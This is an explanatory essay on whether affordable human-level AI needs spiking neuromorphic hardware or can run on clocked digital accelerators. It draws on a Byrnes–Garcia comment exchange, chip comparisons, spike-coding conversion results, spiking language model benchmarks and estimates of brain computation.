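# Whether human-level AI needs spiking hardware to be affordable, or whether digital accelerators are enough

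## The disagreement and the two kinds of chip

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, and its cells communicate by brief electrical pulses. Neuromorphic engineering, a branch of chip design, copies parts of that arrangement in silicon. Its best-known chips run spiking neural networks, in which each artificial unit builds up input over time and sends a pulse, or spike, once the total crosses a threshold. Nearly all current AI runs instead on digital chips that multiply and add large tables of numbers in time with a clock. One of these chips can draw hundreds of watts, and a large AI model may run on many of them. Some people therefore expect human-level AI to be affordable only on spiking hardware. Others expect ordinary digital chips to be good enough once engineers tailor them to the right algorithms.

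### The exchange between Byrnes and Garcia

Both positions appear in a short exchange of comments under "Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain", a June 2020 blog post by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can reason and learn across as wide a range of subjects as capable people can.) Byrnes argues that people can work out what the brain's circuits usefully do, and write ordinary code that does the same, without understanding how the cells do it. In a side note, he added that he saw no sign that neuromorphic hardware would matter for AGI, and that, as far as he understood, most people working on it were trying to build low-power sensors.

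Jon Garcia, a data scientist with a doctorate in computational neuroscience, disagreed with the side note. He accepted that AGI does not need neuromorphic hardware as such, that the first version that scales will probably run as software on chips not designed for it, and that a small server farm might even control a robot body. But he thought anyone who wants to come near the brain's efficiency in power and space will need something like neuromorphic hardware. He expected that developers will "eventually" have to convert the algorithms to spiking or event-based chips to make them "competitive, affordable, and scalable", "at least" for robots that carry a human-level intelligence in a brain-sized computer.

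Byrnes replied with a rough estimate that a computer could be some 10,000 times less energy-efficient than a brain before its electricity cost as much as a minimum-wage worker. He agreed that existing processors would be slower and scale worse than a chip tailored to the algorithm, and he assumed that people would build such chips very quickly. But he expected them to look like typical digital ASICs (application-specific integrated circuits, chips for one family of tasks), "with a clock and flip-flops and registers and whatnot", because engineers are good at designing those and they would probably be adequate. He put the chance that the first ASIC able to run a human-level algorithm would use spikes at under 10% but not below 1%, and said he had little basis for the number. He said he had no clue what chips superhuman AIs might design many years later.

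Byrnes conceded the point about general-purpose processors at once, so comparisons of spiking chips with general-purpose machines, which are easy to find, can't settle the disagreement. In Physics Today's *A computing hardware approach aspires to emulate the brain* (2023), for instance, James Bradley Aimone of Sandia National Laboratories expects a billion-neuron spiking system to use as little as 200 watts for some calculations that take the most efficient supercomputers 20 kilowatts. Even if that is right, it leaves open how the spiking system would compare with a clocked chip built for the same calculation, which is what Byrnes and Garcia disagree about.

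### From neurons to arithmetic

A neuron is a cell that keeps a small voltage across its membrane. Pulses from other neurons reach it at junctions called synapses, and each pulse raises or lowers the voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength. If the voltage climbs high enough, the neuron fires its own pulse, called a spike. Spikes are all-or-nothing, so a stronger input may cause more spikes or earlier ones, but not bigger ones. In an artificial network, a stored number called a weight takes the place of the synapse's strength.

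The simplest artificial unit of this sort in common use is the leaky integrate-and-fire unit. Basu, Frenkel and colleagues (2022), in *Spiking Neural Network Integrated Circuits*, a review of several dozen chip designs, describe it in words: it adds up inputs in a variable that stands for the membrane voltage, the variable leaks back towards a resting level, and the unit sends a one-bit output and resets when the variable exceeds a threshold. For a unit that moves in discrete time steps, the rule is

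V(t) = λ · V(t−1) + w₁s₁(t) + w₂s₂(t) + … + wₙsₙ(t)

and if V(t) exceeds the threshold θ, the unit sends a spike and V returns to zero. Here V is the stored voltage, each w is a weight, and each s is 1 if that input spiked in this step and 0 if it did not. The leak factor λ lies between 0 and 1. (Some versions subtract a fixed amount in place of multiplying by λ, and some make the unit ignore its inputs for a short while after it fires.)

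For example, a unit might have three inputs, A, B and C, with weights 0.8, 0.5 and −0.2. Its λ is 0.5, its threshold is 1, and V starts at zero.

| Step | Inputs that spike | Calculation | V | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 + 0.8 | 0.8 | none |
| 2 | none | 0.5 × 0.8 | 0.4 | none |
| 3 | B and C | 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 − 0.2 | 0.5 | none |
| 4 | A | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.8 | 1.05 | spike; V returns to 0 |

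Input A spiked alone in steps 1 and 4, but only the spike in step 4 made the unit fire, because some charge remained from step 3. This leftover charge acts as a memory. The unit also needs little arithmetic, because each input is either 0 or 1, so it adds the weight or leaves it out and never has to multiply. Four spikes arrived, so there were four synaptic events (each is one spike passing through one synapse) and four additions.

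The leak takes a multiplication in every step, even step 2, when no spikes arrived. A chip can wait and multiply by λ² when the next spike comes, but then it has to track how long the unit went without input. With 1,000 inputs of which 1% spike in a given step, a unit does about ten additions for each leak update, so the leak hardly matters, though it starts to matter at much lower spike rates.

Units in ordinary neural networks take multi-bit numbers as inputs and have no V to carry over:

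y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

With the same three weights and the inputs 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5, the sum is 0.72 + 0.10 − 0.10 = 0.72. The function f is often the rectifier, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With the rectifier, this unit outputs 0.72. Each term takes one multiply-accumulate, which multiplies an input by a weight and adds the product to a running sum. A layer of 1,000 such units with 1,000 inputs each needs a million multiply-accumulates. Each uses a different weight, so a million weights also have to reach the arithmetic circuits. A spiking layer of the same size, with 1% of its inputs spiking, does 10,000 additions per time step, though it usually needs several steps to process each set of inputs. Basu and colleagues cite spiking units' built-in memory as a reason to expect them to suit signals that change over time, such as speech.

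### Clocks, GPUs and ASICs

A digital chip stores intermediate results in small circuits called flip-flops, and a row of flip-flops that holds one number is called a register. The clock is a signal that alternates between low and high, often more than a billion times a second. Every flip-flop takes in a new value once per clock cycle, and the logic has time to settle before the next cycle. Engineers like this design because they can check one stretch of logic at a time and because software does much of the layout. The clock wires keep switching even when no data has changed, which uses energy, although designers can shut the clock off in idle parts of the chip. Asynchronous chips have no shared clock, so neighbouring circuits exchange signals, called a handshake, when a result is ready.

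The clock is different from the time step of a spiking network, though the two are easy to confuse. TrueNorth, IBM's 2014 spiking chip, relies largely on asynchronous circuits, but its whole network advances together, 1,000 time steps a second.

A GPU (graphics processing unit) has thousands of small arithmetic circuits that can run almost any program that repeats the same operation over a lot of data. That flexibility takes extra energy, because the chip has to fetch instructions, schedule them, and move numbers in and out of general-purpose registers. An ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit) saves some of that energy by being less flexible. Google's TPU (tensor processing unit), for example, has a grid of multiply-accumulate circuits, each of which passes its result directly to the next. Recent GPUs also contain dedicated matrix circuits, so the two kinds of chip are now less distinct.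 Both count as digital accelerators, which are clocked digital chips that specialise in neural networks.

### Four properties under one name

"Spiking hardware" bundles together four design choices, and an engineer can make any one of them without the others.

Spiking hardware is named for the pulses, or spikes, it sends in place of multi-bit numbers. Because these spikes are all-or-nothing, the receiving core can add instead of multiply, but each message carries very little information. Intel's Loihi 2, from 2021, lets a spike carry an integer, so one message can replace many, but the receiving core has to multiply again.

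Event-driven circuits work only when a message arrives. The less active the network is, the more energy this saves, and John Paul Strachan of the Jülich Research Center told Physics Today that the brain is "on the scale of 99% idle". Spiking chips can still use a clock, and most of the small digital ones that Basu and colleagues reviewed follow a standard clocked design.

Placing memory beside the arithmetic addresses a different problem. CPUs and GPUs keep their data in separate memory, and moving it back and forth slows the machine and uses considerable energy, as Physics Today explains. The magazine describes neuromorphic units as both processor and memory, which is truer of brains than of most of the large chips. Basu and colleagues class TrueNorth, the first Loihi, SpiNNaker (a machine at the University of Manchester) and the Chinese chip Tianjic as designs that do not compute inside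 their memory. TrueNorth and Loihi keep the weights in ordinary memory circuits close to the arithmetic, so the core still has to fetch them, but from a shorter distance. IBM's NorthPole chip, presented in 2023, shortens the distance in the same way without using spikes.

Analogue circuits imitate a neuron most closely. The charge on a capacitor can represent V, and a small leakage current performs the leak without any arithmetic. BrainScaleS, at Heidelberg University, models its neurons this way and sends the spikes between them digitally. According to Basu and colleagues, some analogue designs run up to 10,000 times faster than biology. They explain that these designs remain a minority among large systems because analogue circuits are sensitive to small differences in manufacture, supply voltage and temperature, which makes them hard to program and control.

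Here is how six chips fall out on the four choices. SpiNNaker2 is the successor to SpiNNaker, from Dresden and Manchester.

| Chip | What units send each other | What sets off the work | Where the weights are | Circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrueNorth | One-bit spikes | Spikes, within a shared time step | On the chip, in each core | Digital |
| Loihi 2 | Spikes that can carry an integer | Spikes, within a shared time step | On the chip, in each core | Digital |
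| SpiNNaker2 | Spikes, or multi-bit numbers for ordinary networks | Messages that wake clocked processors | In each core, with more memory outside the chip | Digital |
| NorthPole | Multi-bit numbers | The clock, on a fixed schedule | On the chip, in each core | Digital |
| GPU | Multi-bit numbers | The clock | Mostly in separate memory | Digital |
| TPU | Multi-bit numbers | The clock | Mostly in separate memory, with large buffers on the chip | Digital |

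The last column is the same in every row. Of the six large neuromorphic platforms that Basu and colleagues compare, only BrainScaleS and Neurogrid use analogue neurons, and the other four are fully digital. TrueNorth and Loihi 2 are digital ASICs in the ordinary sense of the term. So when Byrnes predicts a "typical digital ASIC" and Garcia predicts event-based neuromorphic hardware, the two chips they have in mind may differ in only a couple of columns. The commenter nearly said this in a later reply, writing that the first neuromorphic AGIs might run on analogue chips with ordinary, non-spiking units, and that it was too early to rule out neuromorphic hardware, "spiking or not". Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory made a related point about deep-learning accelerators, telling Physics Today that companies already build ones that implement abstractions of neurons, without claiming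 that they are neuromorphic.

Comparing the chips in the table can help identify which properties make them efficient. NorthPole differs from a GPU mainly in where it keeps the weights, and from TrueNorth mainly in its lack of spikes and event-driven circuits. Tianjic runs both spiking and ordinary networks, without TrueNorth's asynchronous (clockless) circuits. In the figures that Basu and colleagues collected, Tianjic reaches about 650 billion synaptic events per joule, against 400 billion for TrueNorth at its best, and both chips come from the same generation of manufacturing (28 nanometres). They differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate a cause, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that spiking chips are efficient mainly because they lack a clock.

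### A strong claim and a weak one

The claim that human-level AI needs spiking hardware can mean two things. The strong claim is that no human-level AI will be affordable without it. One affordable system on ordinary digital accelerators would refute that, and Byrnes thinks such a system is likely. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gave a 75% chance that a single high-end retail machine available at the time could run a human-level AI, given a few years of work on the algorithm's efficiency. Garcia does not hold the strong claim either, and has granted that the first such AI will probably run on hardware not designed for the purpose.

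The weak claim, which Garcia holds, is that spiking hardware will become necessary eventually, or for some uses. The usual example is robots that carry their own power supply. This claim is harder to test, partly because "eventually" has no date. It is also compatible with most of what Byrnes wrote, since his figure of under 10% covers only the first generation of dedicated chips. To establish the weak claim, someone would have to name a use in which a spiking chip beats the best clocked chip that engineers could build for the same job. They would also have to show that the advantage comes from the spikes or the event-driven circuits, and not from keeping the weights close to the arithmetic, which a clocked chip can also do.

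## Whether brain-like algorithms depend on spikes

Garcia argues for spiking hardware on the grounds that if human intelligence runs on spiking neurons, a chip with spiking units seems the natural place to run the same algorithms. Byrnes, unconvinced, replied that the algorithms may be poorly suited to spikes, and that evolution may have "found a way to shoehorn" them onto spiking neurons because nothing else was available. He called this a legitimate possibility but said he had no good sense of how probable it was.

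If he is right, an algorithm copied from the brain would work without spikes, though spikes might still save energy.

### The case for spikes

A neuron that either spikes or stays silent in each of five time steps can produce 32 different patterns, which can carry up to 5 bits. Counting the spikes distinguishes only six cases, from zero spikes to five, and so keeps at most 2.6 of those bits. An algorithm that uses the exact timing can therefore use more information.

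Timing also makes some calculations easy. Suppose several neurons send one spike each, and the time of each spike stands for a number. A receiving neuron with strong weights fires almost as soon as the first spike arrives, so its spike time is close to the smallest number. *Sustainable AI* (Fono, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the mathematics of spiking networks, describes a proof that one spiking neuron can approximate the minimum of any number of inputs this way. An ordinary network of rectifier units needs more neurons or more layers, at least under certain conditions. But the spiking networks in that proof allow only positive weights, and they are bad at some functions that rectifier networks handle well, such as a sawtooth. With negative weights and suitable thresholds, spiking networks can reproduce any rectifier network, so neither kind is clearly more powerful. A processor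 can also find the smallest of 100 numbers with 99 comparisons, without using a neural network.

Garcia also mentioned random sampling. Many methods of reasoning under uncertainty draw random examples and average them, and a noisy neuron that fires with probability 0.6 draws one example per time step. Analogue chips are attractive here because, if the circuit's physics supplies the noise, they don't have to compute random numbers. Digital spiking chips such as TrueNorth and Loihi have to generate pseudo-random numbers, which any clocked chip can do. The method is also slow, since the estimate of that 0.6 still has a typical error of about 0.05 after 100 steps.

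The last argument for spikes concerns learning. Some learning rules are local, meaning that they adjust a connection using only information available at that connection, whereas standard training of ordinary networks sends error signals back through every layer. Local rules would suit a chip that stores each weight beside the circuits that compute with it, but they don't require spikes. Spike-timing-dependent plasticity, which biologists have observed at many synapses, uses only the spike times of the two neurons. It strengthens a connection if the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one, and weakens it if the sending neuron fires shortly after. Hebbian rules, which strengthen a connection in proportion to the product of the two units' activities, are just as local and work with ordinary numbers.

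Byrnes argued that a fast serial processor can imitate a slow parallel one, but not the reverse. A neuron needs about a millisecond to fire, so a brain can perform at most several hundred dependent steps per second, while a clocked chip can perform a billion. The algorithms of human intelligence might have shortcuts that call a fast serial subroutine, and nobody would find them by studying brains, because no brain could have used them. This is speculation, and Byrnes didn't name a brain algorithm with such a shortcut. Garcia admitted that he had trouble seeing how some key brain algorithms would run on spiking neurons at all. His example was hierarchical free-energy minimisation, a theory in which each level of the brain keeps reducing the error in its predictions about the level below.

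### Why neurons spike

Neuroscience offers two main explanations for spikes, and they bear on the disagreement differently.

The first reason neurons use spikes is distance. A voltage fades quickly along an axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's output. If it falls to 37% of its size with every millimetre, less than 0.01% remains after a centimetre, and some human axons are about a metre long. A spike survives because channels in the membrane rebuild it all along the way. They rebuild every spike to the same size, so small disturbances don't add up. Digital chips do much the same with repeaters, which restore the zeros and ones on a long wire, and those wires carry multi-bit numbers without difficulty.

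The retina fits this explanation. Its light-sensitive cells and the bipolar cells behind them pass signals over a fraction of a millimetre, mostly using smoothly varying voltages. The ganglion cells, whose axons run to the brain, use spikes. So Byrnes was not quite right that biology had only spiking neurons to work with, but this exception supports his argument, because it shows that biology often does without spikes over short distances. Distance can't fully explain the use of spikes, though, because many neurons in the cortex also send them to neighbours less than a millimetre away.

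The second explanation is energy. Every spike lets charged particles into the cell, which then has to use energy to pump them out. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie estimated in 2003 that the energy supply of the human cortex allows an average of less than one spike per neuron per second. This limit favours codes that use few spikes, and makes it unlikely that the brain encodes anything urgent by slowly counting one neuron's spikes. People can recognise what is in a picture in about 150 milliseconds, and at one spike per second a typical neuron would send no spikes in that time.

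The brain must therefore rely on timing, averages over many neurons, or both. Zhao, Omidi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models with At Most One Spike per Neuron*, note that a noisy population can signal a rate in a shorter window than a single neuron can, but that this takes more memory. This part of the biology supports Garcia more than the axons do, because chips also have limited energy. But only the pressure to keep most units quiet carries over to chips, and ordinary networks can also have many units whose output is zero.

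### From an ordinary network to a spiking one

Conversion is a more direct test. If engineers can translate a network from ordinary numbers into spikes and back without changing its answers, the algorithm doesn't depend on either format.

The oldest method is rate coding, in which the number of spikes represents the value. To send 0.6 over five steps, a unit without a leak receives 0.6 in every step and adds it to V. When V reaches 1, the unit fires and subtracts 1 from V. V is 0.6 after step 1. In step 2 it reaches 1.2, so the unit fires and V drops to 0.2. V rises to 0.8 in step 3 and 1.4 in step 4, when the unit fires again and V drops to 0.4. In step 5 V reaches 1, and the unit fires a third time. Three spikes in five steps represent 3/5, or 0.6. A receiving unit with a weight of 0.5 adds 0.5 for each spike and gets 1.5, which is 0.3 per step, the same as 0.5 × 0.6.

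The value 0.7 would also produce three spikes, because five steps allow only six levels: 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Finer values need more steps. To match an 8-bit number, which has 256 levels, a rate code needs 255 steps.

Time-to-first-spike coding represents a value by the timing of a single spike. An early spike means a large number, a late one means a small number, and no spike means zero. Five steps again give six levels, but 0.6 takes one spike instead of the three needed in rate coding. However, Fono and colleagues point out that this code is sensitive to noise. If the spike for 0.6 arrives one step late, the receiver reads 0.4, whereas a rate code gives 0.6 regardless of when its three spikes arrive within the five steps.

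Some of the language models in *SpikingBrain* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) use a third code, which writes the spike count in binary and sends one digit per step. The receiver doubles the value of a spike with each step. Here is 0.6 in each code.

| Code | Spikes in each step (1 = spike) | Number of spikes | How the receiver reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate | 0 1 0 1 1 | 3 | Three spikes out of five steps |
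| First spike | 0 0 1 0 0 | 1 | Step 3 of 5 means 0.6 |
| Binary digits, lowest first | 1 1 0 | 2 | 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 fifths |

An 8-bit number sent as binary digits needs eight steps instead of 255. But this is how a digital chip sends a number down a single wire, so it is hardly a neural code any more.

Tang (2026), in *NEXUS*, goes all the way in that direction and builds logic gates out of integrate-and-fire units. A unit with two inputs of weight 1 and a threshold of 1.5 fires only if both inputs spike, which makes it an AND gate. With a threshold of 0.5, it fires if either input spikes, which makes it an OR gate. A constant input of 1.5, a weight of −1 and a threshold of 1 make a NOT gate. From these gates Tang assembles adders, then complete floating-point arithmetic, then every operation in a language model, with a separate spike channel for each of the 32 bits in a number. The converted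 models, up to the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, score exactly the same on their tasks as the originals. ("Bit-exact" is slightly generous, since the outputs differ by about six units in the last binary place on average.)

Tang's construction proves that spiking units can run any algorithm that a digital chip can, but it is a much weaker argument for using spikes. Each unit decides within a single step, so the construction doesn't use the memory in V or the timing of spikes. It amounts to a digital processor rebuilt out of neurons, with five neurons for a single exclusive-or gate.

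### From a spiking network to an ordinary one

Translation in the other direction bears more closely on Byrnes's guess, because it starts with spikes and asks whether a clocked chip could do without them. Yan, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives*, prove that for rate coding it could. Take a spiking unit that runs for T steps, and suppose that

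- V starts at zero and doesn't leak,
- the unit subtracts the threshold θ from V when it fires, and
- its total input in every step is at least zero and less than θ.

Then an ordinary unit can match its output exactly with ⌈log₂(T+1)⌉ bits, where the brackets mean rounding up.

The proof is short. If V is below θ at the start of a step and the input is also below θ, their sum is below 2θ, so one spike is always enough to bring V back under the threshold. V therefore ends every step somewhere between 0 and θ. Now add up all T steps. Everything that came in either left as a spike, at θ each, or is still in V:

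w₁k₁ + w₂k₂ + … + wₙkₙ = θ · (number of output spikes) + V(T)

Each k is the number of spikes one input sent over the whole window. Since V(T) is less than θ, the number of output spikes is the left-hand side divided by θ, rounded down. This is an ordinary weighted sum followed by a rounding step. The result is a whole number from 0 to T, which gives T+1 possible outputs. Storing the output takes 3 bits for 5 steps, 4 bits for 15 steps, and 8 bits for 255 steps.

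The times of the spikes have dropped out of the equation, and only the counts remain. Under these assumptions, then, five rounds of spikes do the work of one small integer. (Yan and colleagues use the pairing to compare the energy of two networks that do the same job.)

Real networks break the assumptions, most obviously because they have negative weights. Suppose the threshold is 1 and a unit receives 0.6, 0.6 and −0.6 in three successive steps. V reaches 1.2 in step 2 and the unit fires, so the negative input in step 3 comes too late to cancel the spike. If the −0.6 comes first, V never gets above 0.6 and the unit doesn't fire. The ordinary unit would output zero in both cases, because the total is 0.6 either way. A leak also makes the output depend on the order of the inputs, because old inputs count for less than new ones.

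Yan and colleagues acknowledge that such small errors can build up from layer to layer, so they also compared matched pairs of whole networks, including image classifiers and language models. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, a spiking network with eight time steps scored 92.94% and its ordinary counterpart with 4-bit numbers scored 92.93%. The largest gap in the image tests was 1.7 percentage points, in favour of the ordinary network. On seven language tests, with three time steps, the two versions scored within 1.1 points of each other. But these networks began as ordinary ones, so the results can't rule out that a network designed around spikes from the start would lose more accuracy without them.

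The theorem also leaves out timing codes. If all 32 spike patterns over five steps mean different things, 3 bits are too few to distinguish them, but 5 bits are enough because each pattern is itself a 5-bit number. A clocked chip can store that number, or the time of each spike, and apply whatever rule the neuron applies. A brain algorithm that depends on precise timing could therefore run on a clocked chip, but it might need a lot of computation because the chip could no longer use a simple weighted sum. Nobody in this exchange has identified such an algorithm that human-level intelligence is known to need.

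### How people train spiking networks

Engineers train ordinary networks by gradient descent, calculating how a small change in each weight would change the error and then adjusting the weights to reduce it. Spikes make this difficult because a small change in a weight usually doesn't change whether a unit fires, so the gradient is zero. At the point where the unit starts to fire, the gradient is undefined.

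The most popular fix is the surrogate gradient. The network runs forward with real spikes, but when the training program works backwards, it treats the sudden jump at the threshold as a smooth slope. Because V carries over from step to step, the program also has to work back through the time steps, a method called backpropagation through time. With four time steps, a GPU does roughly four times the work of an ordinary pass and has to store every unit's V from every step. Silent units save it little work, because it normally multiplies their zeros along with everything else.

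A second approach uses spike times. A unit's firing time usually shifts smoothly when a weight changes, so it has an exact gradient except where a spike appears or disappears. EventProp, which Timo Wunderlich and Christian Pehle published in 2021, uses this to calculate exact gradients and passes errors back only at the times when spikes occurred. Zhao and colleagues also train their one-spike-per-neuron models on spike times. In the models' linear layers, each output time is a weighted sum of the input times plus a constant, so a GPU can calculate it like any ordinary layer. The models treat spikes before a midpoint in the time window as positive and later ones as negative.

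Local rules avoid the backward pass. In e-prop, which Guillaume Bellec and colleagues introduced in 2020, each synapse keeps a running record of how its recent activity affected its neuron. When an error signal arrives, the synapse multiplies it by this record and adjusts its weight. The network doesn't need to store its history, which would be a large advantage for a chip that learns while in use. But the rule is less accurate because it ignores some of the ways one neuron affects the error through others. None of the language models below were trained this way.

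The builders of the largest spiking models mostly avoid the problem by starting from an ordinary model that has already been trained. Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) write in *SpikingBrain2.0* that conventional spiking neurons are poorly suited to large-scale training, because GPUs need to work in parallel and training needs precise numbers. In both SpikingBrain projects, the team removes the neurons' leak and collapses all the time steps into one. The program divides each value by a threshold that adapts to the typical size of the values, then rounds the result to an integer. The GPU works with these integers, which become spikes only if the model later runs on spiking hardware.

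Conversion therefore takes little computation. The first SpikingBrain models needed about 150 billion tokens (word fragments) of further training, which Pan and colleagues put at less than 2% of the computation of training from scratch. Most of that went into changing the attention mechanism, the part of the model that relates each word to earlier ones. The spike coding for the 7-billion-parameter model took about an hour and a half on one GPU. The 5-billion-parameter text model in SpikingBrain2.0 needed only 14 billion tokens and about 4,700 GPU-hours. Pan and colleagues describe the integers and the spikes as "mathematically isomorphic", which is close to what Yan and colleagues' theorem implies. This equivalence also means that the spikes add nothing to these models' capabilities.

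### How accurate spiking language models are

Spiking language models have grown quickly, and their accuracy depends heavily on how their makers introduced the spikes. The table gives average scores in percent, or on a similar 100-point scale. GLUE is a collection of English comprehension tests, and LAMBADA tests prediction of the last word of a passage. Scores are comparable only within a row, because the papers average different tests.

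| Spiking model | Parameters | Origin of the spikes | Test | Spiking | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WE-Spikingformer | 109 million | Surrogate gradients | GLUE | 66.3 | 79.6 |
| TTFS-BERT Large | 340 million | Training on spike times | GLUE | 82.3 | 85.3 |
| TTFS-GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | Training on spike times | Commonsense questions | 49.5 | 51.6 |
| TTFS-GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | Training on spike times | LAMBADA | 39.4 | 51.2 |
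| SDLLM | 7 billion | Conversion of Llama 2 | Six question sets | 66.4 | 70.4 |
| SDLLM | 13 billion | Conversion of Llama 2 | Six question sets | 70.5 | 73.2 |

The most fully spiking model has the weakest result. *Winner-Take-All Spiking Transformer for Language Modeling* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained WE-Spikingformer directly with surrogate gradients and removed the non-spiking parts that other spiking language models keep. In a version with a slightly different neuron, accuracy rose from 62.3 with two time steps to 65.7 with four and 67.4 with eight. Models that predict the next word failed to learn at all with a form of spiking attention that works well on images. On commonsense questions, a 0.4-billion-parameter spiking model scored 43.2 and an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 44.3. We can conclude very little from this comparison, because guessing would score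 about 42 and both models had trained on only 100 million tokens.

Zhao and colleagues' one-spike models do much better and are the best evidence so far that a timing code can support a language model of some size. They still fall behind ordinary models where precision matters. At 1.5 billion parameters, the spiking model's perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, was 26.6, against 20.4 for the ordinary GPT-2. Zhao and colleagues attribute the gap on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a long passage, to small timing errors that build up before that word. They call the gap in language modelling the main open problem for this kind of model.

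Converted models lose the least performance. The largest SpikingBrain model has 76 billion parameters, of which it uses about 12 billion for each token, and Pan and colleagues report results comparable to those of ordinary open-source models. The text model in SpikingBrain2.0 keeps more than 95% of the average score of Qwen3-4B, the Chinese open model it was converted from. Spike coding accounts for only a 0.69% drop, compared with 0.24% for a second version that Pan and colleagues made for GPUs using 8-bit floating-point numbers. Most of the shortfall therefore probably comes from the new attention mechanism, which also produces the project's largest speed gains. Those gains occur on very long texts and are achieved on ordinary GPUs.

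SDLLM's accuracy gain over QuaRot, an established method for compressing the same model to 4-bit numbers, comes from how it rounds values, not from the spikes. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Spike-driven Large Language Model*, report that the 7-billion-parameter version scores 66.4, while QuaRot scores 59.7. SDLLM first rounds each value to one of 16 integers, using a new procedure that keeps rounding errors away from the most important parts of the signal. It then unfolds each integer into a train of positive or negative spikes with the same total, which doesn't change the result. Sixteen levels fit in 4 bits, so a clocked chip could use the same integers and get the same score.

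## How much computation and memory a brain-scale system needs

If brain-like algorithms can run with or without spikes, the choice between chips depends on cost, which depends on how much computation is needed. Many people still start from the estimate in Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), for example, adopts his preferred figure.

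### Counting synaptic events

The brain has about 100 billion neurons. By most estimates, each has 1,000 to 10,000 synapses on average, for a total of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. Carlsmith estimates that each synapse receives an average of 0.1 to 1 spike per second. Multiplying the number of synapses by this rate gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events per second.

Many older estimates are higher, mostly because they assume faster firing. Ray Kurzweil's 1999 estimate assumes 100 trillion connections, each performing 200 calculations a second, for a total of 2 × 10¹⁶ per second. Some neurons can fire over 100 times a second, but Lennie estimated from energy use that neurons in the cortex average 0.16 times a second. He found that an average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Recordings also tend to over-represent the most active cells, which raises measured averages.

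Byrnes, in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, lowers the top of Carlsmith's range to 10¹⁴. He traces the figure of 10¹⁵ synapses to an unexplained number in a talk and to a calculation that treated all neurons like the cortex's pyramidal cells, which have unusually many synapses. Other counts support him. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, for example, uses 170 trillion synapses. At Lennie's rate of 0.16 spikes per second, these would produce about 2.7 × 10¹³ events per second, near the bottom of Carlsmith's range.

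### Operations per event

Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 operations per event, where an operation is one addition or multiplication. The low figure is the single addition that an integrate-and-fire unit makes for each spike. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough, since one study found that each synapse holds at least 4.7 bits of information.

The high figure covers effects that a single addition leaves out. A spike's effect on the receiving cell rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and one published estimate allows 40 operations for that response. Synapses also often release no transmitter when a spike arrives. Carlsmith rounds up to 100 operations to cover these and other complications, which gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second.

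Updating neurons may take more computation than processing synapses. A neuron with 1,000 synapses that each receive 0.1 spikes per second gets one spike every 10 milliseconds on average, so a program that updates the neuron every millisecond does ten updates for each synaptic addition. The Izhikevich model, a popular simplified model of a neuron, takes 13 operations per millisecond, or 1.3 × 10¹⁵ per second for 100 billion neurons. The more detailed Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks currents through the membrane's ion channels, takes about 10¹⁷ per second for the same number of neurons. Carlsmith considers the Hodgkin-Huxley model overkill, and he notes that a program might need far fewer updates if it collected inputs for a while and then calculated when the neuron would have fired.

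His count also assumes that a silent synapse requires no computation. A program that updated 10¹⁴ synapses every millisecond would need 10¹⁷ operations per second, at least 1,000 times the number of events. An engineer who works on AI chips counted this way in a comment on Byrnes's post and got 6.8 × 10¹⁶. But software can avoid the extra work too. A 2009 brain simulator that Carlsmith cites updated its neurons at every step but its synapses only when spikes arrived.

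Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ operations per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain at any task, given the right software. He sees a less than 10% chance that it would take more than 10²¹. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶ as its central value and gives a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷, because the question "has no canonical answer".

All of these budgets should be enough, but the minimum could be much lower. Carlsmith's summary, Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, compares estimating these budgets to counting the bricks in an old bridge. That many bricks would be enough to build a bridge, but a better design might need fewer.

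The summary also gives an estimate based on the retina rather than on synapse counts. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer could do the retina's work with 10⁹ calculations per second. The brain is 1,000 to a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use, so the whole brain would need 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second. But Moravec assumed that the retina only detects edges and motion, and it does a lot more. Estimates based on neural networks that predict the retina's output more closely give 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ for the whole brain. This range is too wide to narrow the synapse-based estimate much.

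### Simulating neurons or running their algorithm

Byrnes allows one operation per event, and suspects that even this may be too many. He cites a model of cortical neurons that needs only logical ANDs and ORs. In his simplified version, a neuron's synapses form clusters of ten neighbours. A cluster responds only if all ten receive spikes together (an AND), and the neuron receives a signal if any cluster responds (an OR). Byrnes doubts that real clusters are so separate, but the model shows that a neuron could compute something simpler than a weighted sum.

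At one operation per event, 10¹⁴ events per second require 10¹⁴ operations per second, close to the 8.3 × 10¹³ that an RTX 4090, a high-end gaming GPU, can perform. Byrnes calls 10¹⁴ a very conservative upper bound because he expects that running the brain's algorithm directly would take fewer operations than simulating the neurons that carry it out.

His example is a laptop that has to multiply two numbers. It can multiply them directly in a few clock cycles, or it can simulate, transistor by transistor, a pocket calculator's chip multiplying them. Both methods give the same answer, but the simulation takes orders of magnitude longer because it has to keep track of thousands of transistors and wires.

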